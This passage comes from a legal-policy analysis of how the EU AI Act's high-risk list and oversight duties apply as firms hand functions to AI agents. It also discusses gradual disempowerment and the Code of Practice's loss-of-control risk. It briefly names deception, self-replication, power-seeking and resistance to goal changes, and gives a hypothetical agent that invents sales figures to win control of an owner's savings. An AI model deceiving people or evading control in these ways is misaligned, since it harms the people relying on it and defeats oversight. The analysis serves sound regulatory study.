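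The European Commission would also limit point 2 to cases where a member state has identified the operator as critical under a separate directive on the resilience of essential services (paragraph 190). The same pressure sensor could therefore be high-risk in one town's waterworks but not in another's. Operators may keep their status confidential, so a provider may not know whether its customer is critical. Under the draft, the provider can comply anyway, or the customer can demand compliance in the contract without explaining why.

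The examples are not fully consistent. Under paragraph 184, a system is a safety component if it detects maintenance needs that, if unmet, could lead directly to physical harm, yet a tool that predicts maintenance for gas pipelines is excluded because independent safety systems remain in place. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is a safety component when it supports decisions on load distribution or shutdown, but not when it only gives the operator more information to check. Most operators would struggle to tell which of these two kinds of grid system they have.

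Most of the planning remains outside point 2. An agent could decide which substations to renew first, which supplier to buy gas from and how much spare capacity to pay for without being a safety component. These decisions determine how safe and reliable the network is over several years, and they can lead to blackouts, but not directly enough for point 2 to apply. If the agent cuts power to some districts to keep the grid from collapsing, it performs a safety function and point 2 should apply. This is less certain if it draws up a rota for sharing out a planned shortage, because the rota might serve fairness or cost rather than the protection of the grid.

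### Which decisions the list covers

Outside safety and elections, the functions that match the list are mostly decisions about identifiable people, such as who gets a job, a shift, a loan or care. Decisions about an organisation's overall direction rarely match, even when they affect the same people more. This fits the reasons the European Commission gives for the entries. Applicants and claimants depend on a more powerful body for their livelihood, and the entries protect them from discrimination and error. A supplier that loses a contract or a programme that loses its budget is not in that position, although the people who work for it or rely on it may be.

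The courts provide the best exceptions. Point 8(a) also covers cases that are not about natural persons, and the draft expressly includes commercial arbitration between businesses (paragraph 429). A tool that helps arbitrators decide which of two companies owns a patent or owes €200 million is therefore high-risk, even though it evaluates no individual. Helping judges interpret the law is enough (paragraph 418), so the same entry should cover a tool that helps constitutional judges decide whether a pension law is valid, although no entry would cover the AI that helped a ministry write that law.

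Point 4, on employment, covers two more cases. The first is a decision to change everyone's working hours, so an agent that moves a company's shifts from day to night needs human oversight even if it treats all workers identically and assesses none of them individually. The second is senior appointments, since point 4 isn't limited to junior staff. An agent that shortlists candidates for chief executive is high-risk, and its choice may shape the company for a decade. If the board appoints nobody and lets the agent make the chief executive's decisions, the list covers only the decisions that concern staff.

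## Delegation that builds up across unlisted functions

When an agent takes over most of a company's decisions, the few that concern staff can trigger the human oversight duty, but the rest do not count toward it, however many there are. This is because, under Article 6, a provider compares each of a system's intended uses with the high-risk list separately, and nobody assesses how much the customer has delegated in total.

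### The test in notation

Number a firm's functions from 1 to n, and let i stand for any one of them. Outside regulated products, three yes-or-no facts determine whether the duty applies to function i. Each has the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- Lᵢ: the function matches a use listed in Annex III;
- Uᵢ: the firm uses an AI system intended for that function;
- Fᵢ: the filter in Article 6(3) exempts the system.

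The duty, Aᵢ, is then:

Aᵢ = Lᵢ × Uᵢ × (1 − Fᵢ)

Total delegation needs two more quantities. Let dᵢ be the share of the decisions in function i that the firm leaves to AI, from 0 to 1, and let wᵢ be the function's weight, meaning how much it matters to the firm as a fraction of the whole. The weights add up to 1. Total delegation, D, is:

D = Σ wᵢ × dᵢ

The formula for Aᵢ does not include D or any fact about the firm's other functions. A firm's D could rise from 5% to 90% while every Aᵢ stayed at zero.

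The degree of delegation matters a little within a listed function. Under paragraph 71 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can cite human involvement as evidence that a task is only preparatory, so delegating less can make the filter apply. Paragraph 75 combines linked agents, but only when they carry out parts of the same listed purpose. It would combine three agents that jointly reject a job applicant, but not three that jointly run a warehouse.

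In a hypothetical example, two firms each have 50 equally weighted functions, five of which are on the high-risk list. A furniture maker delegates only CV ranking to AI, and does so fully. Its total delegation is 2%, and Article 14 applies to the ranking tool. A wholesaler keeps people in charge of the five listed functions and fully delegates the other 45. Its total delegation is 90%, but Article 14 applies to none of its systems.

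Some functions matter more to a firm than others, and hiring may well matter more than booking travel. If each listed function carried 10% of the total weight, the furniture maker would have delegated 10% and the wholesaler 50%. The furniture maker would have delegated more than the wholesaler only if the five listed functions together carried over five-sixths of the weight.

At three functions a quarter, the wholesaler would take 15 quarters, a little under four years, to reach 90%, and the last handover would have the same legal status as the first. Gardhouse and colleagues make the related criticism that an agent's risks often emerge as it gets new permissions or enters new settings, and the Act does not then raise the obligations to match. They also point out that overseeing interacting agents requires information about the whole ecosystem, which no single participant can collect. The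 wholesaler's management could count its own handovers, but each of the 45 vendors knows only what it sold.

Lᵢ is less clear-cut than it looks in the formula. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation, in which experts tried to classify 106 uses of AI and could not reach a firm answer for nearly 40%. Lawmakers had not yet settled the final text, and the draft guidelines have since answered many such questions. Still, a cautious provider may build in human oversight for a doubtful function, so the duty's practical reach could be somewhat wider than the five functions in the example.

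### An agent sold for everything

The wholesaler's result changes if it uses one general agent instead of 45 narrow tools. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, an agent that its vendor markets for any business task, with no clear exclusions, is high-risk even if the customer never uses it for hiring. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption and notes that many providers of general-purpose AI expressly advertise uses in human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. The wholesaler's agent could easily be marketed this way, and Article 14 would then apply to a system that performs all 45 unlisted functions.

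Whether the duty then extends to those functions depends on how broadly one applies paragraph 297, which limits the compliance assessment of a credit-scoring system to its high-risk purpose. If a credit agency sold the same score to a bank for mortgage decisions and to a retailer for choosing who gets a catalogue, it would have to show compliance only for the mortgage decisions.

There are decent reasons to apply the same limit to agents. The European Commission explains in paragraph 10 that a system's intended purpose matters for judging compliance as well as for classification. Without some limit, the vendor of a general agent would have to demonstrate proper oversight of even routine tasks, such as buying printer paper, which is hard to reconcile with a law that imposes its heavy duties on a small set of uses.

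The case against rests partly on the sentence's placement. The Commission put it in the section on credit and did not repeat it among the principles for all listed uses, although it discusses systems made of several parts there. Article 14 also requires people to be able to oversee the "system", with no exception for its harmless functions. Paragraph 10 can also support the case against. If the vendor has promised an agent for everything, purchasing is part of its intended purpose just as hiring is, and an assessment based on intended purpose would have to include both.

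Some version of the limit will probably apply, if only because the alternative is so burdensome. The vendor would then test the agent on job applications, write instructions for recruiters and design a screen that shows them why the agent rejected someone. The wholesaler would appoint an overseer who understands recruitment, or nobody if it never uses the agent to recruit. But an overseer trained in employment discrimination has no particular reason to notice that the agent has moved 80% of the firm's orders to one supplier.

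On the wider reading, the vendor would have to make all 45 functions open to oversight. But it would look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in each function, and its assessment would still not include D. The wholesaler could also delegate the same decisions by buying 45 separate tools. No provider would find its tool on the list, and the rule on linked systems would not combine the tools, because together they serve no listed purpose.

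### Why the total might matter

A high total of delegation is not obviously bad. Firms already leave payroll to software and deliveries to contractors, and few people think those firms have lost control as a result. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the main argument for worrying about the total in *Gradual Disempowerment*, though they are concerned more with whole societies than with single firms.

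They observe that people influence large institutions deliberately, through tools such as voting and consumer choice, and also by being needed. Companies need willing workers, and governments need productive taxpayers and cooperative officials, so these institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. If AI does the work, that dependence weakens, and people lose an influence that no law gave them. A state that draws its revenue from AI companies' profits, for example, has less reason to care whether its citizens can earn a living.

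Delegation to AI can build up without anyone intending it or deciding on the total. Each handover can make sense to whoever decides on it, because the AI is cheaper, faster or better at the task. A firm that holds back may lose business to one that doesn't, so competition pushes even reluctant managers to delegate. Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state also reinforce each other. For example, people with less economic power have less political influence to protect the power they still have.

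80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by a non-profit that gives career advice, stresses that people could lose power in this way even if developers prevented AI systems from scheming or seeking power. Oversight under Article 14 might miss this, because an overseer looks for anomalies, malfunctions and wrong outputs, and every output could be correct in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

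Something similar could happen on a smaller scale inside the wholesaler. After ten handovers, its managers can still judge the agent's work because they did those jobs themselves until recently. After 45 handovers, most of the people who knew the suppliers have left, and the board approves plans it cannot independently check. It can still vote them down, but it would have no alternative to offer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of several routes to catastrophe, makes the same point about civilisation as a whole, that formal authority can persist after effective influence has gone.

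The analysis also gives a reason to interpret D cautiously. Under its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of regaining it, and it does not assume that dependence on AI always leads to this. By that standard, a wholesaler at 90% that could switch off its agents and rehire its buyers within a month is in a better position than one at 60% that could not. D does not measure how easily a firm can reverse a handover or who keeps the remaining influence. An owner who sets the agents' goals may have more control over the company than before, while the employees have almost none.

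Someone would also have to set the weights by deciding how much each function matters. A shareholder, a warehouse worker and a resident of the town that depends on the firm would weigh the functions differently. To regulate the total, lawmakers would have to choose among these weightings, which the present list does not require them to do.

### Criticism of the argument

The most developed published criticism is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper from the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences. It examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario together with one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička welcomes the attention to economics, politics and culture in both scenarios, but considers them technologically deterministic because the technology advances and society mostly gives way.

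Jedlička's central objection is that the two scenarios contain many feedback loops in which one loss of influence leads to another, but none in which people notice what is happening and push back. He finds this sociologically implausible. People act on how they interpret events, and their reactions can change the outcome, as when a rumour that a bank is failing causes the withdrawals that ruin it. Societies also contain groups with opposed interests, which organise and fight. He therefore expects the path to branch, reverse or jump, and thinks a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

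He suggests that the anticipation of very advanced AI may cause a social rupture before it arrives. Someone who accepts his criticism should therefore expect less quiet drift and more conflict.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that they describe where present incentives lead if nobody changes them, and that they propose countermeasures, which would be pointless if they thought the outcome was fixed. Competition can also defeat resistance, since a firm whose staff block automation may lose its customers to one whose staff did not. But they would need evidence that competition usually overcomes resistance. Licensing rules, trade unions and consumer boycotts have all slowed the adoption of profitable technologies, so the question is at least open.

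Jedlička's objection is stronger for some functions than for others. Drivers will notice if an agent starts dismissing them, and they can go to a union, a lawyer or a newspaper, but hardly anyone will protest when an agent takes over the choice of packaging supplier. The listed functions are mostly those where an identifiable person gets hurt and can complain, so public resistance is most likely where the Act already requires human oversight. Unlisted functions can pass from people to machines without giving anyone a grievance, so a gradual shift seems most plausible there.

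Other objections hold that people would not suffer even if AI came to do nearly everything. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) answers several of them with a mathematical model of how closely an AI's goals must match human interests for people to stay above a baseline of welfare once the AI hardly needs them. One objection is that economic growth will make it cheap to support people. The paper largely concedes this. If human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, people can stay above the baseline even with an imperfect match. The pessimistic result assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that it always has another use for the resources, and the paper accepts that this assumption may be false.

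Another objection is that institutions will protect people whatever the AI's goals are. The paper replies that binding institutions only move the problem to whoever enforces them, which under the AI Act means national authorities and the AI Office. If a market surveillance authority let an agent decide which companies to inspect, that use probably wouldn't fall under any entry in Annex III either, because the law enforcement entries concern individuals and criminal offences. But moving the problem to an enforcer is still progress if voters and courts can hold the enforcer accountable, as they can today.

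No country has reached high levels of delegation, so none of these exchanges rests on measurements of what happens to institutions at those levels. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, which is reason enough to find out how much has been delegated in total, but it does not show how much can be delegated safely.

### Staff matters as a tripwire

Two arguments reach opposite conclusions about how the high-risk list would apply as a firm automates. Both are based on the wording of Annex III rather than on data.

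According to the first, the gap matters little in practice because any agent that runs a business will soon touch staff matters. The record so far supports this. Anthropic's vending agent tried to recruit a security guard, and the agent in charge of the Stockholm café needed people to make the coffee. The invented firm with 50 functions gives a rough idea of the odds. If it chose functions to delegate blindly, the chance of avoiding all five listed ones would be:

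| Functions delegated | Chance that none is listed | Chance that at least one is listed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 42% |
| 10 | 31% | 69% |
| 20 | 7% | 93% |

A firm that delegated 20 functions without regard to Annex III would therefore almost certainly trigger Article 14 for at least one of them. But a company's lawyers can read the list, and the cheapest way to comply is to leave the listed functions with people and automate the rest. The list may even encourage this, since it makes delegating a listed function more expensive and doesn't change the cost of delegating the others. Even a firm that does trigger the duty, for example by delegating hiring, would need human oversight of hiring and little else if the limit in paragraph 297 holds for agents.

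The opposing argument is that a firm with fewer employees has fewer listed functions. Hiring, shift allocation, performance monitoring and dismissal all require workers. Suppose the wholesaler's five listed functions are all of this kind and people still carry them out, while AI handles the other 45. Total delegation is 90%. Then the last employees leave and the company doesn't replace them. The five functions disappear because the company no longer hires or supervises anyone. AI handles all 45 remaining functions, so total delegation rises to 100%, although the company has handed over no new functions. Article 14 still doesn't apply to any of them.

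If the firm used AI to help choose whom to dismiss during the transition, the list would apply, since recommending dismissals is a listed use. That protects the employees while they are leaving, but it has no effect on how the firm makes its decisions once they have gone.

This second argument also has limits. The entries on credit, life and health insurance, public benefits and policing protect people outside the organisation, so a bank with no staff would still need oversight for a system that scores mortgage applicants. Many businesses will need human workers for a long time, as the café did. Using AI to select self-employed contractors can also be a listed use, so replacing staff with freelancers would not take a company outside the list. The argument applies best to firms that handle information or goods, sell to other businesses and could run with very few people.

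Of the two arguments, the tripwire argument better describes the present, when nearly every firm has employees, but it weakens as automation proceeds. Employment entries protect the most people while firms are labour-intensive and total delegation is low, but they lose their effect on a firm once AI makes most of its decisions.

### How much firms have handed over so far

Many surveys track AI use, but they do not measure how much work is delegated to AI in total. In the United States, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and the pollster Gallup asks employees how often they use it at work. Use is higher in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, than in most others. In the EU, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to the statistical office Eurostat.

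The three surveys are not comparable, since the Census Bureau counts businesses of all sizes, Gallup counts people, and Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms. All three measure use of AI, and people can use AI without delegating a decision to it. An employee who has a chatbot correct the spelling in an email is a user, and so is a buyer who asks for a comparison of three suppliers and then decides for herself. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, every professional given a model's advice was using AI, but they often went against its grades even when those clearly favoured one applicant.

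Use can therefore be high where there is almost no delegation, and low where there is a lot. If a company replaces its only buyer with an agent and nobody else there uses AI, a survey of its employees would find no users, because the buyer no longer works there. A survey of businesses would count the company once, the same as a company that uses AI to tidy up its meeting notes.

The boundary between the two can also shift without anyone deciding to move it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses a system that can only give advice but gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. The system's own answers affect how quickly that happens. Checking at launch whether any single answer could do much harm therefore misses influence that builds up later. In the notation above, dᵢ can rise from 0.1 to 0.9 while the software, its instructions and its intended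 purpose stay the same. The provider classifies the system before selling it, and a manager who gradually stops reading the reasons behind its recommendations has not modified it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, however, treats following a model's advice as harmless unless it leads people to a distorted view of reality or to judgements that are not really their own. The paper connects this to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario through competition. Teams of people and AI may make choices that people alone would not endorse, and still drive out purely human teams because the mixed teams are more efficient. A buyer who follows good advice 95% of the time may be fully in control. To find out, someone would have to look at how she decides, because counting how often she agrees with the software would not show it.

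How much a firm can sensibly delegate also depends on what agents do well. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an agent may match or beat people at some tasks and fail badly at others, in ways that are hard to predict, which researchers call "jaggedness". A careful firm therefore has a reason to delegate some functions completely and keep others with its staff.

Some firms will delegate work to an agent before it is as good as a careful employee, because an agent that does most of the job for a small fraction of the salary may look like a bargain. Language models that act as judges also tend to favour their own output, so a firm that uses an AI system to choose between a plan from its staff and one from an agent could delegate more than the quality of the work justifies.

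Total delegation in most firms is probably still low, but that is a guess from indirect evidence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, which would come close to measuring D for the economy. The Census Bureau, Gallup and Eurostat surveys only count who uses AI, so a company that had handed 45 of its 50 functions to AI would look much like any other user in their data.

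## Duties that apply without a high-risk listing

The wholesaler that handed 45 unlisted functions to agents has no human oversight duty under Article 14, but it and its suppliers still have other duties. The heaviest duties apply to the companies that make the most capable models, regardless of how their customers use them. Providers and deployers of ordinary systems must also avoid manipulation, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and train their staff. Data protection, labour and financial law add further rules, some of which require a person to oversee the system.

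### When a model poses systemic risk

*Article 51* places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model also enters the class if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). That is 100 times the computation at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

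Autonomy matters when the Commission designates a model by decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's parameters, training data and computation, its level of autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of its users. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". This should matter most for smaller models, since the largest already qualify through computation. If a developer used only 10²⁴ operations to train a compact model that carries out long tasks using a browser and a bank account, the Commission could still designate it.

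The resulting duties would fall on the model's maker, not on the firm that delegates work to the model. Annex XIII also presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This threshold comes closer than anything in Annex III to measuring how widely firms rely on one model, though it is based on the number of users rather than the decisions they have delegated.

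Under Article 55, part of which appears in RGPD's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, which include adversarial testing, where testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that come from the model's use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

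The Act defines a systemic risk as a risk that is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The effect can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). A slow loss of human influence over the economy could plausibly count as harm to society as a whole, though it would be hard to fit into the narrower aims of Article 14.

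A company that adapts someone else's model rarely takes on these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become model providers only in exceptional cases. The wholesaler could fine-tune a model on ten years of its own purchase orders without taking on any duties under Article 55.

### Four named risks and an open track

Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A provider that does not sign must show compliance another way.

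The chapter on safety and security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is the part that matters for delegation. Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies its systemic risks, writes scenarios for each one, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. If they are not, it must reduce them or hold the model back. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office and keeps monitoring the model after release.

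Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks by compiling a list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and deciding which of them are systemic. It must draw on examples that include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power.

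The chapter defines harmful manipulation, which is relevant to policy work, as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". A model that slanted its summaries to push a prime minister towards one policy would fit this definition, but a model that gave honest advice would not, even if the prime minister adopted that advice every time.

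### Whether willing delegation is a loss of control

The chapter defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". At 90% delegation, the wholesaler's managers can still give their agents new instructions, switch them off or have the vendors change them, so on an ordinary reading of the definition, nobody has lost control of a model.

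The causes named in the chapter support this reading. They include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in goals. These mostly describe models that escape or work against the people in charge, rather than models that work as intended and to which people willingly hand over decisions.

The chapter's account of loss of control could be read more broadly. Suppose the wholesaler has dismissed all its buyers, and its warehouse would be empty within a week if the purchasing agent stopped. The managers can press the stop button, but not without serious harm to the business, so their ability to shut the agent down is arguably only formal. The chapter says that loss of control "may" emerge from the causes it names, which does not exclude others, and the signatories have agreed to interpret the text in light of its purpose.

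The narrow reading is still better, because the definition is about control of a model, whereas the wholesaler has lost the ability to do its own purchasing. It could switch to a competitor's model and be just as dependent. Testing the first model more thoroughly would not have revealed the problem.

Researchers often use "loss of control" more broadly than the Code does. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply methods for analyzing industrial accidents and describe pathways ranging from an AI that rapidly copies itself off its developer's servers to gradual disempowerment. The Code's definition fits the gradual pathways poorly, although it fits the sudden ones well.

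### Whether the open track could cover it

Cumulative delegation fits sensibly under the headings of concentration of power, economic security and democratic processes. To count as systemic, though, a risk must have three essential characteristics, two of which are a significant effect on the EU market and the ability to spread at scale through the value chain. Those two would be easy to show if thousands of firms relied on a few models for their purchasing.

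The remaining condition is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The experts who led the drafting take this to mean capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models, and they wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Ordering packaging does not need a frontier model, and a firm could hand over many routine functions like it to cheap two-year-old models. The risk from that part of the total would not be specific to high-impact capabilities. But running and coordinating all 50 functions may well need the best models available, so the condition is easier to meet at the high totals that worry Kulveit and colleagues.

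The chapter also names six characteristics that add weight to a risk. Cumulative delegation seems to have four of them. It grows with model capabilities and with the number of users, can set off further risks, and may be hard to reverse. It does not have the other two, which are taking effect quickly and depending on a small number of actors. Signatories also have to consider possible sources of systemic risk, including the level of human oversight, the model's access to tools and the number of its business users.

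The open track could therefore include cumulative delegation, but the provider draws up the list. The provider must take account of relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office, so either could raise the subject. If the provider then concluded that the risk was not systemic, the AI Office would have to show that this conclusion was wrong.

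A provider that did accept the risk would have few good ways to reduce it. The chapter's examples of safety measures include filtering outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, limiting access and giving AI agents identifiers so that others can trace them. These measures suit a model that might help someone build a weapon, but none of them ensures that the wholesaler has a competent person in its purchasing department. The provider could restrict how much of a business its customers may hand over, but it has little reason to do so voluntarily because it earns more when they hand over more.

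### What the maker of the model can see

A provider can assess this kind of risk only if it knows how customers use the model. Signatories must monitor their own products that contain the model, so a company that sells both a model and an agent should learn something about the work the agent does. For products built by others, the chapter suggests methods such as user feedback, incident forms, public forums and privacy-preserving logs. Before release, testing must match the settings in which the provider expects people to use the model. If the provider bases that expectation on how others already use similar models, the chapter covers only integrations "known to the Signatory".

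Even with good logs, a provider cannot tell whether a buyer checked an instruction to order 4,000 boxes. It also does not know which functions the customer still performs itself, or whether the customer has kept anyone who could take over. If the wholesaler's 45 tools run on five companies' models, each company sees only part of the traffic. If a vendor runs an openly available model on its own servers, the model's maker may see nothing.

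Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. The Code narrows one of these gaps, because the report to the AI Office must describe how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it. Reports from all the leading companies could give the AI Office a rough picture of which business functions AI is taking over. The office would still lack information from deployers, since an ordinary company has no duty to tell anyone how much it has delegated.

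### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, require access to a model for testing and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and fine the provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover.

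The office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses a provider's risk assessments with the provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these talks a "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where talking is not enough, but it gives no example of such a case. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) expects the same order. Lawfare argues that the office's choices in these first months will determine whether providers treat the Code as a serious compliance framework or a voluntary gesture.

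Quiet talks may work well for a risk like help with biological weapons, where both sides know what to test, but cumulative delegation is a risk that somebody first has to notice. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of watching developments at the frontier and considering what they meant for its work. They recommended a foresight unit, and 100 staff for the AI safety unit alone. The Omnibus has since added a requirement to give the office adequate resources but sets no number, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

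The Commission has acted faster where the harm was obvious. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The investigation concerned X's AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Gradually handing over purchasing decisions to an AI agent is unlikely to produce such clear evidence of harm.

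### Manipulation, disclosure and training

Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting weaknesses that come from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. These bans apply to providers and deployers of any AI system, whether or not it is listed as high-risk. The European Commission considers the bans particularly relevant to agents and says that compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design.

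The ban could cover an agent that invented sales figures to persuade the gift shop's owner to give it control of her savings, but it would not cover one that earned the same control through two months of good results. The ban therefore restricts how an agent can persuade people to delegate, but it does not limit how much they delegate or require anyone to supervise the agent afterwards.

The transparency duties in Article 50 depend on whether an AI system has contact with people or on the kind of content it produces. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* links the rule on chatbots to the risk of impersonation and deceit. If the wholesaler's agent negotiates by email with a supplier's sales manager, its provider must design it so that she learns she is dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. If the agent only compares bids and places orders through another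 company's software, she may never interact with it, so this duty may not apply. Even where it does apply, the duty to disclose does not require the firm to supervise the agent.

One part of Article 50 encourages human review. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated. The deployer is exempt if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility. A ministry that publishes an AI-drafted policy paper therefore has to label it or have an official check it. The incentive to review is modest because a label is easy to add, and the rule does not cover internal drafts. The official could also review only the wording, long after the substance was fixed in the AI draft.

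The AI literacy duty in Article 4 applies whatever an agent does. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, lawmakers softened the duty because a strict one would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller firms. Training helps because a buyer who has learned how agents fail is more likely to question a strange order. But Article 4 does not require the wholesaler to keep a buyer, and there is nobody to train if the function has no staff.

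### Decisions about individuals

Other EU laws apply to an agent depending on what it does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps nine kinds of agent to the laws that their actions trigger. A recruitment agent falls under both the high-risk rules and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An accounting agent that checks invoices, sends them for approval and triggers payments mainly falls under data protection law, because it handles employees' and suppliers' details. Stricter rules apply if it also judges people's creditworthiness or gives investment advice.

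Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

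This right covers some functions that Annex III leaves out, such as car insurance. If an insurer's AI agent cancels a driver's policy with no human involved, and losing cover is serious enough for the driver, she can ask for a person to review the decision. The right may also help a household if a machine refuses its request for tax remission, although in that case the law that authorises the automated decision sets the safeguards.

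Unlike Annex III, Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that are solely automated. A decision falls outside the article if a person has real influence over the outcome, but a token signature should not be enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the article harder to avoid by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

However, Article 22 protects one person at a time and usually helps only after a decision has gone against them. Companies have no rights under it, so a supplier that is a limited company cannot use it to challenge the wholesaler's agent. It also does not cover dividing a budget or drafting a law, because neither is a decision about an identified person. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate package. White & Case reported, after the AI Omnibus entered into force in July 2026, that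 this package was still under negotiation.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. Digital labour platforms must oversee the automated systems that monitor these people or help to decide their assignments, pay and working time. They must have enough competent staff with the authority to override these systems, and must involve workers' representatives in evaluating the systems' effects on workers at least every two years. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

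The AI Act allows such rules because Article 2(11), as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the EU and its member states protect workers more strongly. The directive puts the duty on the company that uses the system, and the regular evaluations it requires can reveal patterns that are not visible in any single decision. But most of the decisions it covers are already on the high-risk list. The directive does not require a delivery platform to oversee an agent that chooses which cities to enter and what to charge restaurants, as long as those choices do not affect the riders' work or pay.

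### Trading algorithms

EU financial law requires human oversight of algorithmic trading, an operational function that involves no applicant, claimant or worker. The main rules are in Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's directive on investment markets, and in a technical delegated regulation. They apply when a computer algorithm decides whether or when to place an order, or at what price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". The lack of human involvement is therefore part of what triggers the duty, whereas it makes no difference under Annex III.

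The investment firm that uses the algorithm must set limits on the price, value and number of its orders before they go to market. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. While the algorithm trades, the trader in charge of it and a separate risk-control function must both monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

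Orders are placed too quickly for anyone to approve each one, so people set limits beforehand, watch for breaches and stop the system if necessary, much as Baum and colleagues propose for agents. The rules exist because errors can spread quickly and damage others in the market. In August 2012, faulty software cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

These rules also cover more of the firm than Article 14 does. Each year, the firm must review and validate its trading algorithms, their strategies and how it governs them. This comes closest to a legal duty to review automation as a whole, but it covers only trading. Packaging is not a financial instrument, so the wholesaler's agent could place 10,000 orders a day for it without any of these controls.

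The case for extending the model to purchasing has two weaknesses. Markets connect firms so closely that one faulty trading algorithm can hurt many of them within minutes, whereas a bad order for boxes mostly hurts the company that placed it. Software can also check trading prices, volumes and limits exactly, but a limit on how far an agent may change a company's strategy would be much harder to write.

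### The duties side by side

The table compares what the duties add when an agent does unlisted work.

| Duty | Who owes it | Running a firm | Drafting policy | Allocating resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk duties (Article 55) | Makers of the most capable models | Tests of the model, no overseer in the firm | The same, including tests for manipulation of decision-makers | Tests of the model, no overseer of the budget |
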